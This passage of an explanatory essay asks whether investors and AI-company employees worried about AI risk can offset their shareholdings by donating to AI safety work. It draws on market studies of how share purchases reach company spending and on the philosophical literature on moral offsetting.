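# Offsetting investments in AI companies with donations to AI safety work

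## Who faces the question, and the argument for offsetting

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous also own part of the companies that build it. One proposal, called offsetting, is that they keep the investment and donate to AI safety work to make up for whatever harm the investment does. The idea resembles a carbon offset, where a traveller takes a flight and pays someone else to cut emissions. Some critics think the investment does no harm worth offsetting, while others think the donation does no good or does harm of its own.

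The question of offsetting arises only for people who take the dangers of AI seriously and have a stake in it. Those dangers include criminals using AI models to attack computer systems or design weapons, and humans losing control of the models altogether. A stake here means any financial interest in a company that builds or supplies advanced AI, held directly or through a fund.

### Stakes and safety work

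Many people hold a stake in AI companies without having chosen to. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's size, and many retirement savers invest this way in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that together made up 48.68% of the index's value in October 2026. His list is broad, including eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment alongside 29 companies directly in AI. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg analysis, gives a narrower count, with the chip designer Nvidia alone at about 8% of the index and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together at about 15% more. Bloomberg also found that more than 70 pension funds had about 44% of their share investments in technology companies.

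Other people chose their stake in AI companies. Someone who buys Nvidia or Alphabet shares on the stock exchange usually does so because they expect AI to make money. Employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in stock, which can be worth far more than their salary if they joined early. A few people also invested in AI companies when these were still private start-ups. One is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who invested early in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work among other causes. An early private investor normally gives money to the company itself, whereas the buyer of a listed share normally pays another investor. This difference matters a good deal for how much harm a stake can do.

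AI safety work is a loose label for several activities that aim to reduce the danger from advanced AI:

- Technical researchers look for ways to make models do what people intend, and for ways to tell from a model's internal computations when it will not.
- Testers probe new models for dangerous abilities and for deceptive behaviour.
- Policy staff draft rules and advise governments, and advocates campaign for such rules in public. Public First Action, an American group that presses for AI safeguards, received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).
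- Fellowships and courses train people to enter the field.

A donor who gives "to AI safety" may be funding any of these, and the reasons to expect the money to help differ for each.

The same forecast can lead someone both to own AI shares and to fund protection against AI. If AI systems become very powerful, the companies that make them will probably earn a great deal, and the danger will probably grow too. Some investors plan to give their gains away. Some employees of AI companies joined because they thought their employer was more careful than its rivals; Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Other people have left their savings where they were. In *Should I divest from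 AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, one commenter assumed that many of the forum's members were heavily invested and thought there should be a stronger push to sell.

### Anthropic's listing

Until late 2026, the fortunes of Anthropic's employees and early backers were mostly on paper. On 18 November the company priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, selling 980 million shares for $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The price has swung widely since. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), the shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November and stood at $121.04 on 3 December. On 21 December Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the stock, so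 people who save through those funds will become part-owners of Anthropic without buying the shares themselves.

The listing also set up a very large amount of promised giving, which will reach charities through three channels.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the most conditional promise. They have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price and would be worth about $163 billion at the 3 December close. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes notes that the founders have not yet settled amounts, timing or recipients.

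The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns, also faces the question. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and allowed its board to add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. The filing shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $102 billion at the 3 December price.

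Employees are the third channel, and the one closest to the individual decision. About half of the staff pledge shares to charity through a matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, made when the shares stood near $95, of about $23 billion in employee pledges and roughly $53 billion in company matches. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock is matched at three to one. Other shareholders bear the cost, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found among the figures that Anthropic showed prospective investors before the sale.

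These sums are not yet an offset, because nobody has earmarked them for AI safety. Anthropic's announcement of the fund mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. It rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of what safety advocates do. Employees can direct their own gifts, but global health and animal welfare charities are also courting them, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

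Most insiders are also still a few months from having to choose between selling and keeping their shares, because a lock-up agreement stops them from selling most of their holdings for a time after the listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that non-founder directors and officers, along with current and former staff, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further blocks can be sold between 15 December and 2 February, and a much larger one after the company reports its annual results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first-day allowance was capped at 10% of that group's locked holdings. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

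### Expected value, counterfactual effect and sign

Three ideas recur in every argument about offsetting, and a hypothetical grant can illustrate all of them. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to pay for a safety test of an AI model. The test has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, which the company would then fix, preventing $50,000 of damage to the public. Otherwise, the test finds nothing.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $5,000, before subtracting the cost of the grant. The grant will produce either $50,000 of benefit or nothing, but if the donor made many such grants, their benefit would average $5,000 each.

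The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens if someone does it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the company would have run the same test itself two months later, and that the flaw does its damage evenly over two years. If the flaw exists, the grant then prevents only two months of damage, about $4,200. Its expected value drops to about $420, which is less than the test cost. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns donors that safety work is much less useful to fund if an AI lab might produce it on its own within a couple of months.

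The sign of an act is whether its net effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). The earlier case, where nobody else would have run the test, changes if the published results might teach someone how to exploit similar flaws elsewhere, at a cost of $200,000. This would be a backfire, an outcome in which work meant to reduce a risk increases it. A 1% chance of this backfire lowers the grant's expected value by $2,000, to $3,000. A 5% chance lowers it by $10,000, so the grant does $5,000 of harm on average. The sign flips at 2.5%. A donor who cannot tell whether the probability is nearer 1% or 5% faces sign uncertainty. This differs from not knowing how much good a grant does, because she can make up for a small benefit by giving more, but giving more may make things worse if she does not know the sign.

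### A saver and an employee

Two invented people make the question concrete.

The saver has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. By Bianco's broad count, about $49,000 of that is in AI-related companies. The five companies in the Bloomberg analysis, which don't include Microsoft, account for about $23,000. The broad count is the better starting point for someone who wants to be sure of covering the whole stake, though it includes power companies whose link to AI is indirect. The saver has no influence over any of these companies and can sell the fund on any working day. The saver would probably donate hundreds or a few thousand dollars.

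The employee joined an AI company early and holds $5 million of its stock. If the company is Anthropic, that is about 41,300 shares at the 3 December price, and the same shares were worth $3.4 million at the offer price two weeks before. Most of them are probably under lock-up. If she qualifies for the better matching rate, pledging $1 million in stock would send $4 million to charity. How much of the extra $3 million she can credit to her pledge depends on how much of that stock Anthropic might have donated anyway. Her job also raises the question of whether her work speeds up dangerous AI, but she can decide about the job and the stock separately, because she could resign and keep the shares she already owns.

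### The argument in four premises

People who defend offsetting seldom lay the reasoning out in full. It needs four premises:

1. The stake adds to a harm.
2. A separate good act can make up for such a harm.
3. A donation to AI safety work does at least that much good.
4. Nothing else is wrong with keeping the stake.

The conclusion is that keeping the stake and donating is acceptable. "Separate" in premise 2 means that the person could have done the good act without the harmful one. This is true of both the saver and the employee, since each could sell the stake and still donate. The conclusion leaves open whether selling the stake and giving the same sum would be better.

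Each premise meets a doubt of its own.

- **Premise 1:** one person's shares may make no difference to what a company spends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose answer a commenter quotes in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, advises against investing only where the company "could plausibly be funding constrained".
- **Premise 2:** the people whom a donation protects may not be the people whom the stake endangers, and a benefit to one person does not obviously settle a debt to another.
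- **Premise 3:** safety work may backfire. A commenter in *Should I divest from AI* estimates that all the funding of alignment research so far, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has made the situation a little worse, because it published insights that help others build more capable systems.
- **Premise 4:** it may be wrong to profit from a gamble with other people's lives, whatever one does with the profits, and a stake may also bend its owner's judgement.

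These doubts affect the argument differently. If premise 1 is false, the defender of offsetting loses very little, since a stake that does no harm needs no offset and, given premise 4, the owner may keep it anyway. Premises 1 and 3 are also linked, because the less harm the stake does, the less good a donation has to do to offset it. For the saver, the amount required may be very small, but a donation that does more harm than good cannot offset even a small harm from the stake.

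Premise 4 applies more strongly to the employee, who knows exactly which company she owns and stands to gain far more from its success. Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have given it some weight. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Once her lock-up ends, the employee could also move her stake into a nonprofit instead of selling it or keeping it for herself.

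## What owning shares does to AI development

A stake can only add to the danger from AI if it changes what AI companies do. The most direct way it could do so is by letting them spend more on chips, data centres and researchers. Pass-through is the extra amount an AI company spends for each dollar an investor puts into its shares. At a pass-through of 0.5, a $1,000 purchase leads to $500 of extra spending. Money that the company would otherwise have raised from someone else does not count.

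### New shares and existing shares

A company raises money in the primary market by selling new shares, either privately to a few backers or in a public offering. Investors trade existing shares with one another in the secondary market. Anthropic's November offering was a primary sale, whereas someone who bought its stock at $121 in December paid an earlier holder, and Anthropic received nothing. In some offerings, early backers sell part of their own holdings alongside the company's new shares.

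Buying new shares gives the company cash, but its total funding can still rise by much less than the amount invested. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) point out in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that other investors will usually fund any project that promises a profit after allowing for its risk, so refusing to fund one changes little. An investor makes more difference by funding a project that profit-seekers would turn down.

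The bond market gives an idea of how many other investors are waiting. Meta borrowed €9 billion in November, and *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that investors placed orders for €53 billion. If one of them had stayed away, Meta would almost certainly have borrowed the same amount, perhaps at a very slightly higher rate. But for a start-up with an unproven idea and two interested backers, the pass-through may be close to 1, and it could exceed 1 if a well-known backer's decision persuades others to join.

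### From a share purchase to a data centre

The saver's fund buys nearly all its shares in the secondary market, so its money can reach an AI company only indirectly:

1. The fund buys shares from people who were content to hold them at the old price, so it has to offer slightly more.
2. The share price stays higher, unless other investors respond by selling.
3. Capital becomes cheaper for the company. It gets more cash for each new share it sells, and lenders may accept a lower interest rate because the company could more easily sell shares to repay them.
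4. The company's own stock also goes further. It can buy a start-up or pay an engineer with fewer shares.
5. Managers spend some of the resulting money on AI, and the rest on other things.

Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful*, doubts the second step. If campaigners sell a company's shares and the price drops, traders who care only about profit will buy them at the lower price. He thinks the price probably recovers within about six months, though he accepts that if enough investors left, the rest could not make up the difference.

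The price is unlikely to recover fully, because traders dislike risk. Whoever buys the saver's AI shares becomes more exposed to AI and will want a discount for the added risk. The discount from one saver's sale is above zero but far too small to see in the price.

Share prices can also influence managers when a company isn't raising money. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) describes this as a secondary-market channel, in which managers gain or lose as the share price responds to what they do. An AI executive who owns a lot of stock has a reason to do what raises its price. But an investor who sells her shares in every AI company gives no executive a reason to behave differently from the others. To create that incentive, she would have to favour the companies that behaved better.

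Shares normally carry votes too. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that selling shares for ethical reasons (divestment) tends to hand those votes to people who care less about the harm. The saver gives up no vote by selling, since the fund's managers vote on her behalf. Even a large shareholder might not achieve much at Meta. According to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), the company is creating a class of shares that lets it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

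### How far the price moves

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing it. Their estimate depends on how much of the market's wealth belongs to ethical investors, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. In the United States, ethical investors own less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The two groups of shares also move almost together, so a small extra return is enough to make other investors swap one for the other. On these figures, divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The effect would become significant only if ethical investors owned more than 80% of the market.

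They also looked for the effect in real prices, using the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund tracks. Companies that joined or left the index for ethical reasons saw little change in their share price or cost of capital.

A textbook model with two groups of shares shows where such a small number comes from. If all shares are about equally risky, then roughly:

rise in cost of capital = P × d × e/(1 − e) × (1 − ρ²)

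Here P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, d is the fraction of the market that ethical investors avoid, e is the fraction of total wealth they hold, and ρ is the correlation between the avoided shares and the rest of the market. With P at 6%, d at 0.25, e at 0.02 and ρ at 0.925, the formula gives 0.44 basis points. The result depends heavily on the correlation, and would be zero if the correlation were perfect.

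The study's figures probably don't suit AI shares, because these are a much larger part of the market and may move less closely with the rest. Suppose AI companies make up 49% of the market, as in Bianco's count of the S&P 500, and their correlation with the rest is 0.7, which is only a guess. If investors with 2% of the wealth sold all their AI shares, the cost of capital would rise by about 3 basis points, seven times the original estimate.

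A share's price is roughly next year's payout divided by the gap between the required return and the payout's growth rate. If that gap is 4 percentage points, a 0.44 basis point rise in the required return lowers the price by 0.11%. The investors who caused that rise sold about 2% of each company, so each dollar of shares they sold reduced the company's market value by 5 to 6 cents. With the AI figures, the reduction would be about 38 cents.

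*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) found much larger effects. Using quarterly American data from 1993 to 2018, it estimates that selling a dollar of bonds to buy a dollar of shares raises the stock market's total value by about $5, and that the effect lasts a long time. Because prices and purchases both respond to news, cause and effect are hard to separate. The paper therefore measures how prices responded when large institutions or sectors changed their holdings for reasons of their own.

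Their explanation is that many institutions have little freedom to sell when prices rise. For example, a fund's rules might require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. If share prices rise by 5%, the fund grows by 4%, and so does its target for shares. It therefore sells only about 1% of its shares. If most investors behave like this, a buyer who wants 1% of the market has to push prices up by about 5% before enough of them will sell.

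The $5 figure applies to money moving between bonds and the stock market as a whole. If the saver swapped AI shares for other shares, the effect would be smaller, because investors can more easily find substitutes for an individual company's shares. Gabaix and Koijen report that recent estimates for individual companies are around $1 of market value for each dollar of purchases.

van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2025), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that a common way of measuring how investors respond to prices is badly biased. Investors care about what they can sell a share for later. If a price rise is likely to last, a higher price today also means a higher price next month, so investors have little reason to sell now. A researcher who sees them holding on may wrongly conclude that they barely respond to prices. In one of the paper's examples,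 investors can trade daily and the price shift lasts two years on average. The usual method then finds only 1/730th of their true responsiveness.

Purchases may still affect prices despite that criticism. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that a permanent purchase could plausibly raise the market's value by $2 or more per dollar invested, even if investors face no special restrictions. A saver who holds a fund for thirty years is closer to making a permanent purchase than a trader who sells after a week.

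The estimates differ partly because they concern different trades, and partly because researchers disagree about how readily investors will take the other side of a trade. Moving a dollar from AI shares into other shares plausibly lowers the market value of the AI companies by between about 5 cents and $1.

### From market value to spending

A higher share price brings a company more cash only when it sells new shares, and the gain is proportional to the fraction of the company sold. Anthropic sold about 5.4% of itself in its offering, so each extra dollar of market value at the time would have brought in about 5 cents.

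Multiplying the two effects gives a rough pass-through. If a dollar of share purchases adds $1 to a company's value and the company sells 1% of itself, the pass-through is 0.01. If the dollar adds only 5 cents, it is 0.0005. These figures would be higher if the company also borrowed more cheaply, saved on stock pay, or sold shares several times while the price stayed high. They would be lower if it spent the money on something other than AI.

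A few hundred dollars may almost never change a company's plans, but it could occasionally be enough to cross the threshold for a large decision. A one in 3.3 million chance of causing a company to build a $1 billion data centre amounts to about $300 in expected spending.

### Whether the largest companies need the money

The usual defence of holding shares in big technology companies is that the companies already have all the cash they want. In *Ethical AI investments?*, a forum discussion, one person had sold their shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta because they did not want to invest in the end of humanity. Someone replied that if ethically safe AI investments exist, they are plausibly in the largest companies, which are not really short of cash. On this view, a higher share price gives managers nothing they lack, so buying shares adds nothing to AI development.

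The defence was stronger a few years ago. Several of these companies now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their business brings in. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the September quarter, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, leaving a gap of about $35 billion. Alphabet fell short by $9.1 billion and Oracle by $5.4 billion. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, although Phillips notes that the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

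Borrowing covers much of the gap. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. Such debt now makes up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their books by the middle of the year, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026). They have also taken on about $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt, such as leases and guarantees, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

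Share sales matter more for the saver, because a higher share price brings the company more cash for each share it sells. Rijo reports that Alphabet has raised $84.75 billion in equity and stopped buying back its stock, and that Meta has sold $37.5 billion of new shares. When these companies were only buying back shares, a higher price brought them no cash from share sales.

A company that raises a lot of money isn't necessarily short of it. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its October results, a far bigger drop than any one saver could cause. It still sold $15 billion of dollar notes and €9 billion of euro bonds within three weeks. It paid high interest rates, but there is little sign that the fall in its share price held back its spending.

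Investors may find it easier to slow down Oracle. Moltzen reports that it pays 8.65% on notes due in 2046, compared with 7.35% for Meta's notes due in the same year. Smaller data-centre companies may be even more constrained. According to 樊, chip designers guarantee the resale value of chips that these companies use as collateral, and often invest in the companies as well. A holder of Nvidia shares may therefore be helping smaller companies raise money that they could not raise as easily alone.

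Some companies face shortages that money cannot quickly fix. If chips or electricity are in short supply, extra spending mostly raises their price for a while, and AI development speeds up less than one would expect from the amount spent.

### The saver's $30,000 and the employee's stock

Take the saver's AI stake as $30,000, a round figure between the narrow and broad counts:

| Pass-through | Extra AI spending | Where the figure fits |
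|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Existing shares in a company with ample cash, or a price that fully recovers |
| 0.01 | $300 | Existing shares in a company that is also selling new ones |
| 0.5 | $15,000 | New shares, where other investors would have supplied half the money |
| 1 | $30,000 | New shares that nobody else would have bought |

The first two rows apply to an index fund. Halstead's argument and Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates support a value near zero. The single-company studies that Gabaix and Koijen cite support something nearer 0.01, now that Alphabet and Meta are selling shares. A value of 0.5 or 1 would require the fund to buy new shares from companies with few other backers, which an S&P 500 fund doesn't do.

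Holding shares instead of selling them has much the same effect as buying them. In Gabaix and Koijen's model, selling lowers prices by as much as buying raises them. If the pass-through is 0.01, keeping the fund allows $300 more AI spending than selling its AI portion would.

The employee received her $5 million of stock as pay, so her employer kept money that it might otherwise have spent on her salary. Selling the stock won't reverse that saving and would only put more shares on the market, lowering the price a little. At a pass-through of 0.01, her decision to hold supports up to $50,000 of AI spending, and the higher values in the table don't apply.

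Future pay is different, because an employee who chooses stock over $100,000 in cash leaves that money with the company, much as if she had bought new shares from it. Paying to exercise stock options also gives the company cash. Whatever effect early private investors such as Moskovitz had on AI development came mostly from their initial investment, and they cannot undo it by selling later.

### A small effect at a smaller cost

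In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that many people should reduce their holdings in harmful companies, and that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective. His conclusion seems to contradict Berk and van Binsbergen. He suggests that an investor could give up less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5.

The two analyses are compatible because they compare the effect of selling with different amounts. A pass-through of 0.01 means that the effect is 1% of the amount sold. Christiano compares the effect with what the investor loses by selling, which can be far less. The saver who sells AI shares can put the money into other shares, so she loses only some diversification, and almost nothing on the first small sale.

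Suppose the saver's $100,000 is already in the mix of shares that suits her best, and that AI shares typically do 15 percentage points better or worse than the others in a year. If she is moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of 3 in the standard formula), moving $1,000 out of AI shares adds a risk about as bad for her as losing 34 cents a year. At a pass-through of 0.01, it also cuts AI spending by $10. Moving all $30,000 out cuts spending by 30 times as much, or $300, but the added risk is 900 times as bad, equivalent to losing about $304 a year.

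There is a reasonable case for selling a little, but a weaker one for selling everything. If the saver expects AI shares to outperform, selling even the first $1,000 costs her money she might have given away. Large-scale divestment runs into the same rising costs, because the shares become cheaper and the remaining investors have more reason to buy them.

### Whether extra spending does harm

A few hundred dollars is a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend. Amazon's capital spending in the September quarter averaged about $9,700 a second, though not all of it was for AI. But if AI could kill very large numbers of people, even a small contribution may matter. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra $1 trillion of AI spending raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that smaller amounts raised it in proportion. With 8 billion people alive, the saver's $300 would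 then cause about 0.024 expected deaths and the employee's $50,000 would cause four.

Those numbers depend on the assumption that faster AI development is more dangerous. The argument is that safety researchers need time to learn how to control each generation of models before the next one arrives, and governments need time to write and enforce rules. More spending on computing power brings more capable models sooner but doesn't speed up safety research or regulation as much. Some of the money pays for running existing models for customers, which adds less directly to the danger, though the revenue can fund the next model.

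People who invest in a company because they think it is careful may argue that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so it matters who gets there first. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are affordable and speak to governments with some authority. More money for that company could then reduce the danger even if it speeds up AI development a little.

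The effect of investing in a careful AI company largely depends on how its rivals react. If the company raises $1 billion and wins customers from a reckless rival, which then spends $1 billion less, total spending stays the same and the careful company controls more of it. But if the rival raises another $1 billion to keep up, total spending rises by $2 billion and the careful company is no further ahead. The current competition for chips and data centres makes the second outcome at least as plausible as the first. The careful company may also become less careful as it grows, particularly once its shareholders expect profits that caution would reduce.

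This argument helps the saver little. Her fund does not favour careful companies, and Nvidia's chips go to careful and reckless developers alike. For her, premise 1 is probably true but describes a very small amount of extra spending. The employee has a stronger case if her company makes AI safer, because the spending her stock supports might then do good on balance. But her $5 million in stock gives her a reason to think well of her employer, so it would be useful to get an opinion from someone who owns none.

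## What it means to offset a harm, and when it succeeds

If faster AI development is dangerous, the saver who keeps her AI shares adds a tiny amount to a risk everyone faces, and the employee adds more. Premise 2 is that a separate good act can make up for such a harm. Most philosophical writing on this concerns flying and eating meat. Philosophers disagree about whether offsetting works, partly because they disagree about what it would have to achieve.

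### Wrongness and blame

Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) starts with a man called Jeff, who gave up meat because of the harm farming does to animals. Jeff calculates that a $200 donation to animal welfare charities would prevent as much of this harm as a year of eating meat causes. He would much rather eat meat and donate than do neither, so he goes back to eating meat and gives $200 more each year than he otherwise would.

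The donation offsets the *wrongness* of eating meat if eating meat alone would be wrong but eating meat and donating is permissible. It offsets Jeff's *blameworthiness* if eating meat alone would make him a morally worse person than doing neither, but doing both would not. If it offsets only his blameworthiness, Jeff still acts wrongly each time he eats meat, though he ends up no worse a person overall.

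These definitions include cases that nobody would call offsetting, so Foerster adds three conditions. First, the bad act must still do harm when the person also does the good one. It would be wrong for a parent to leave a child at soccer practice and never come back, but a parent who does come back has not offset anything, because the child is not harmed. Second, it must be possible to do the good act without the bad one. If a rescuer can reach five people in danger only by stepping on the foot of a man blocking the path, the rescue justifies the step but doesn't offset it, because the rescuer had no other way to save them. Jeff could stay vegetarian and give the $200 anyway, which is largely why his arrangement looks suspicious. Third, the person must do the good act to offset the bad one, as Jeff does. Foerster includes this condition mainly because motives affect how much praise people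 deserve.

The saver and the employee could both sell and still donate, so they resemble Jeff more than the rescuer. Whether they meet the harm condition depends on the donation. If it cancels the whole risk the stake created, there is no harm left to offset in this sense, and the owner is in a better position than Jeff. Foerster (2019), in *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting*, takes this view of carbon offsets. He compares buying one to repairing a car's faulty brakes before driving it, which stops the driving from being harmful rather than outweighing its harm.

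### What the main moral theories allow

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so one might expect them all to accept offsetting. They split over which results to compare. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, imagines someone deciding whether to eat a steak. The steak would do 10 units of harm. A $50 donation to an animal charity, from money she would otherwise spend on sneakers, would do 50 units of good. She has four options:

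| Option | Net good |
|---|---|
| Skip the steak, buy the sneakers | 0 |
| Eat the steak, donate | +40 |
| Eat the steak, buy the sneakers | −10 |
| Skip the steak, donate | +50 |

A possibilist thinks an act is permissible only if it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform. She could skip the steak and donate, so eating the steak is wrong even if she donates. An actualist compares what would happen if she ate the steak with what would happen if she didn't. If she would buy the sneakers if she skipped the steak, eating it leads to +40 and skipping it to 0, so she may eat it. Foerster concludes that offsetting wrongness is compatible with actualist consequentialism but not with possibilist consequentialism.

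Askell favours actualism. Her example is someone who has papers to grade and an invitation to the movies, and who knows he will fall asleep when he gets home if he goes. A possibilist has to advise him to go, because he could grade the papers afterwards, but if he took that advice they would stay ungraded. Actualism has an awkward result too, because a person's unwillingness to give can excuse the harm she does. The saver would have to say that she will donate only if she keeps her shares, even though she could sell them and donate the same amount the next day. John, Askell and Wilkinson (2024), in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, make a similar point about air travellers, most of whom could easily pay for an offset without booking a flight.

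Foerster's verdicts on the other main theories are also mixed:

| Theory | Can a good act offset wrongness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do enough good over a whole life | Yes | A very good act can bring the total up to the required level |
| Do enough good with each act | No | The bad act still falls short, whatever else the person does |
| Follow the rules that would do most good if people obeyed them | Probably not | A rule to donate and avoid the harm would do more good |
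| Follow the rules that would do most good if people accepted them | Perhaps | People may keep to a less demanding rule more often |
| Kantian ethics: never treat a person merely as a means | Mostly not | Treating one person well does not change how the bad act treats another |

The Kantian exception concerns duties that people must fulfil only some of the time, such as helping others. Someone who has helped Gail may be free not to help Ben. The exception hardly applies to a stake in an AI company, where the worry is that the owner adds to a danger, which is worse than failing to help.

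Blame is easier to offset than wrongness. On one influential account, a person deserves praise for a good act to the extent that her reasons for doing it match the reasons that make it good. If Jeff donates only to keep his moral record clean, he deserves no praise, because the donation is good because it helps animals. If he donates so as not to leave the world worse than he found it, his motive overlaps with that reason and he deserves some praise. A very good act can offset blame even when the motive is poor. Foerster gives the example of donating a kidney to a stranger, which might outweigh the blame for eating meat even if the donor deserved only 5% of the usual praise. An AI investor who gives mainly to feel entitled to her shares would therefore have to do much more good to offset her blame than one who cares whether the money makes anyone safer.

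### Who is harmed and who is helped

John and colleagues use a broader definition, on which an offset is a separate act that does at least as much good as the first act did harm, and that a person does in order to make the first act permissible. They sort offsets by whom they benefit. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. He could then do one of four things:

- **Prevent the harm.** He catches the brick before it lands.
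- **Compensate the victim.** The brick breaks a bone, and he pays Gemma's hospital bills and helps her around the house.
- **Help other people against a similar harm.** He gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet.
- **Help other people in a different way.** He gives to UNICEF, which helps mothers and children in poor countries.

Most non-consequentialists would say that only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible. Hiroki owes Gemma compensation, but paying her doesn't undo the wrong, and a gift to bricklayers wouldn't even compensate her.

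In the case called Arsonist's Indulgence, Marvin loves starting fires and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then donates a large sum to improve fire safety in new buildings in low-income countries, which prevents at least as many similar deaths. Marvin has protected other people from a similar harm, but he has plainly still done wrong.

Nikita offsets the carbon from her holiday flight from London to Thailand by paying for trees that absorb as much as the flight released. The flight causes an estimated 0.0009 extra deaths this century. The philosophers Broome and MacAskill have argued that a traveller like her harms nobody, since she leaves no extra carbon in the air. John and colleagues reply that weather is chaotic, so releasing carbon over the Atlantic in May and absorbing it in the Congo Basin in June will change where storms and droughts strike decades later. As a result,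 some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be saved. Nikita therefore belongs in the same category as Marvin, although her flight does far less harm.

### The impossibility result

It is tempting to say that Nikita's wrong is small enough to offset and Marvin's is too big. John and colleagues try to close off this answer by proving that five plausible principles cannot all be true. Here "offset" means helping other people against a similar harm:

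1. **Minimal Offsetting.** At least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the person offsets it.
2. **No Extreme Offsets.** Some acts are so wrong that no offset could make them permissible.
3. **Non-Arbitrariness.** If an offset can make one act permissible, some offset can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
4. **Transitivity.** If one act is no less wrong than a second, and the second is no less wrong than a third, then the first is no less wrong than the third.
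5. **Deontic Density.** Between any two acts that differ noticeably in how wrong they are, there is a possible act that is worse than one and less bad than the other.

Suppose, as principle 1 allows, that someone can offset giving another person a paper cut. Principles 4 and 5 guarantee a series of possible acts from the paper cut to murder, each only negligibly worse than the one before. By principle 3, if she can offset one act in the series, she can offset the next, so she can offset murder, which contradicts principle 2.

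John and colleagues give up principle 1. On their view, no gift to other people can make a wrong act permissible, though Nikita may still have a duty to pay for the trees once she has flown. They suspect that people confuse this duty with permission to fly.

Rejecting any of principles 2 through 5 also raises problems. Without principle 2, Marvin could make the fire permissible with a big enough donation. Without principle 3, a $10,000 donation might offset breaking a colleague's arm, while no donation could offset a very slightly worse break. Principle 4 is hard to deny because the seriousness of a wrong seems to be a matter of degree. Someone might reject principle 5 by holding that wrongs fall into separate groups, with murder far worse than anything careless. But an act with a 2% chance of killing someone is a little worse than one with a 1% chance, and acts like these fill the gap between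 the groups.

Principle 3 is probably the weakest of the five. It works in the proof much like the claim that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied repeatedly, that claim absurdly implies that a single grain is a heap, but nobody concludes from this that heaps don't exist. Likewise, there may be wrongs that people can clearly offset and wrongs that they clearly cannot, with unclear cases in between. This reply preserves the possibility of offsetting, but an investor can't use it to determine whether she can offset the wrong of holding her stake.

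### Making the world worse and breaking a rule

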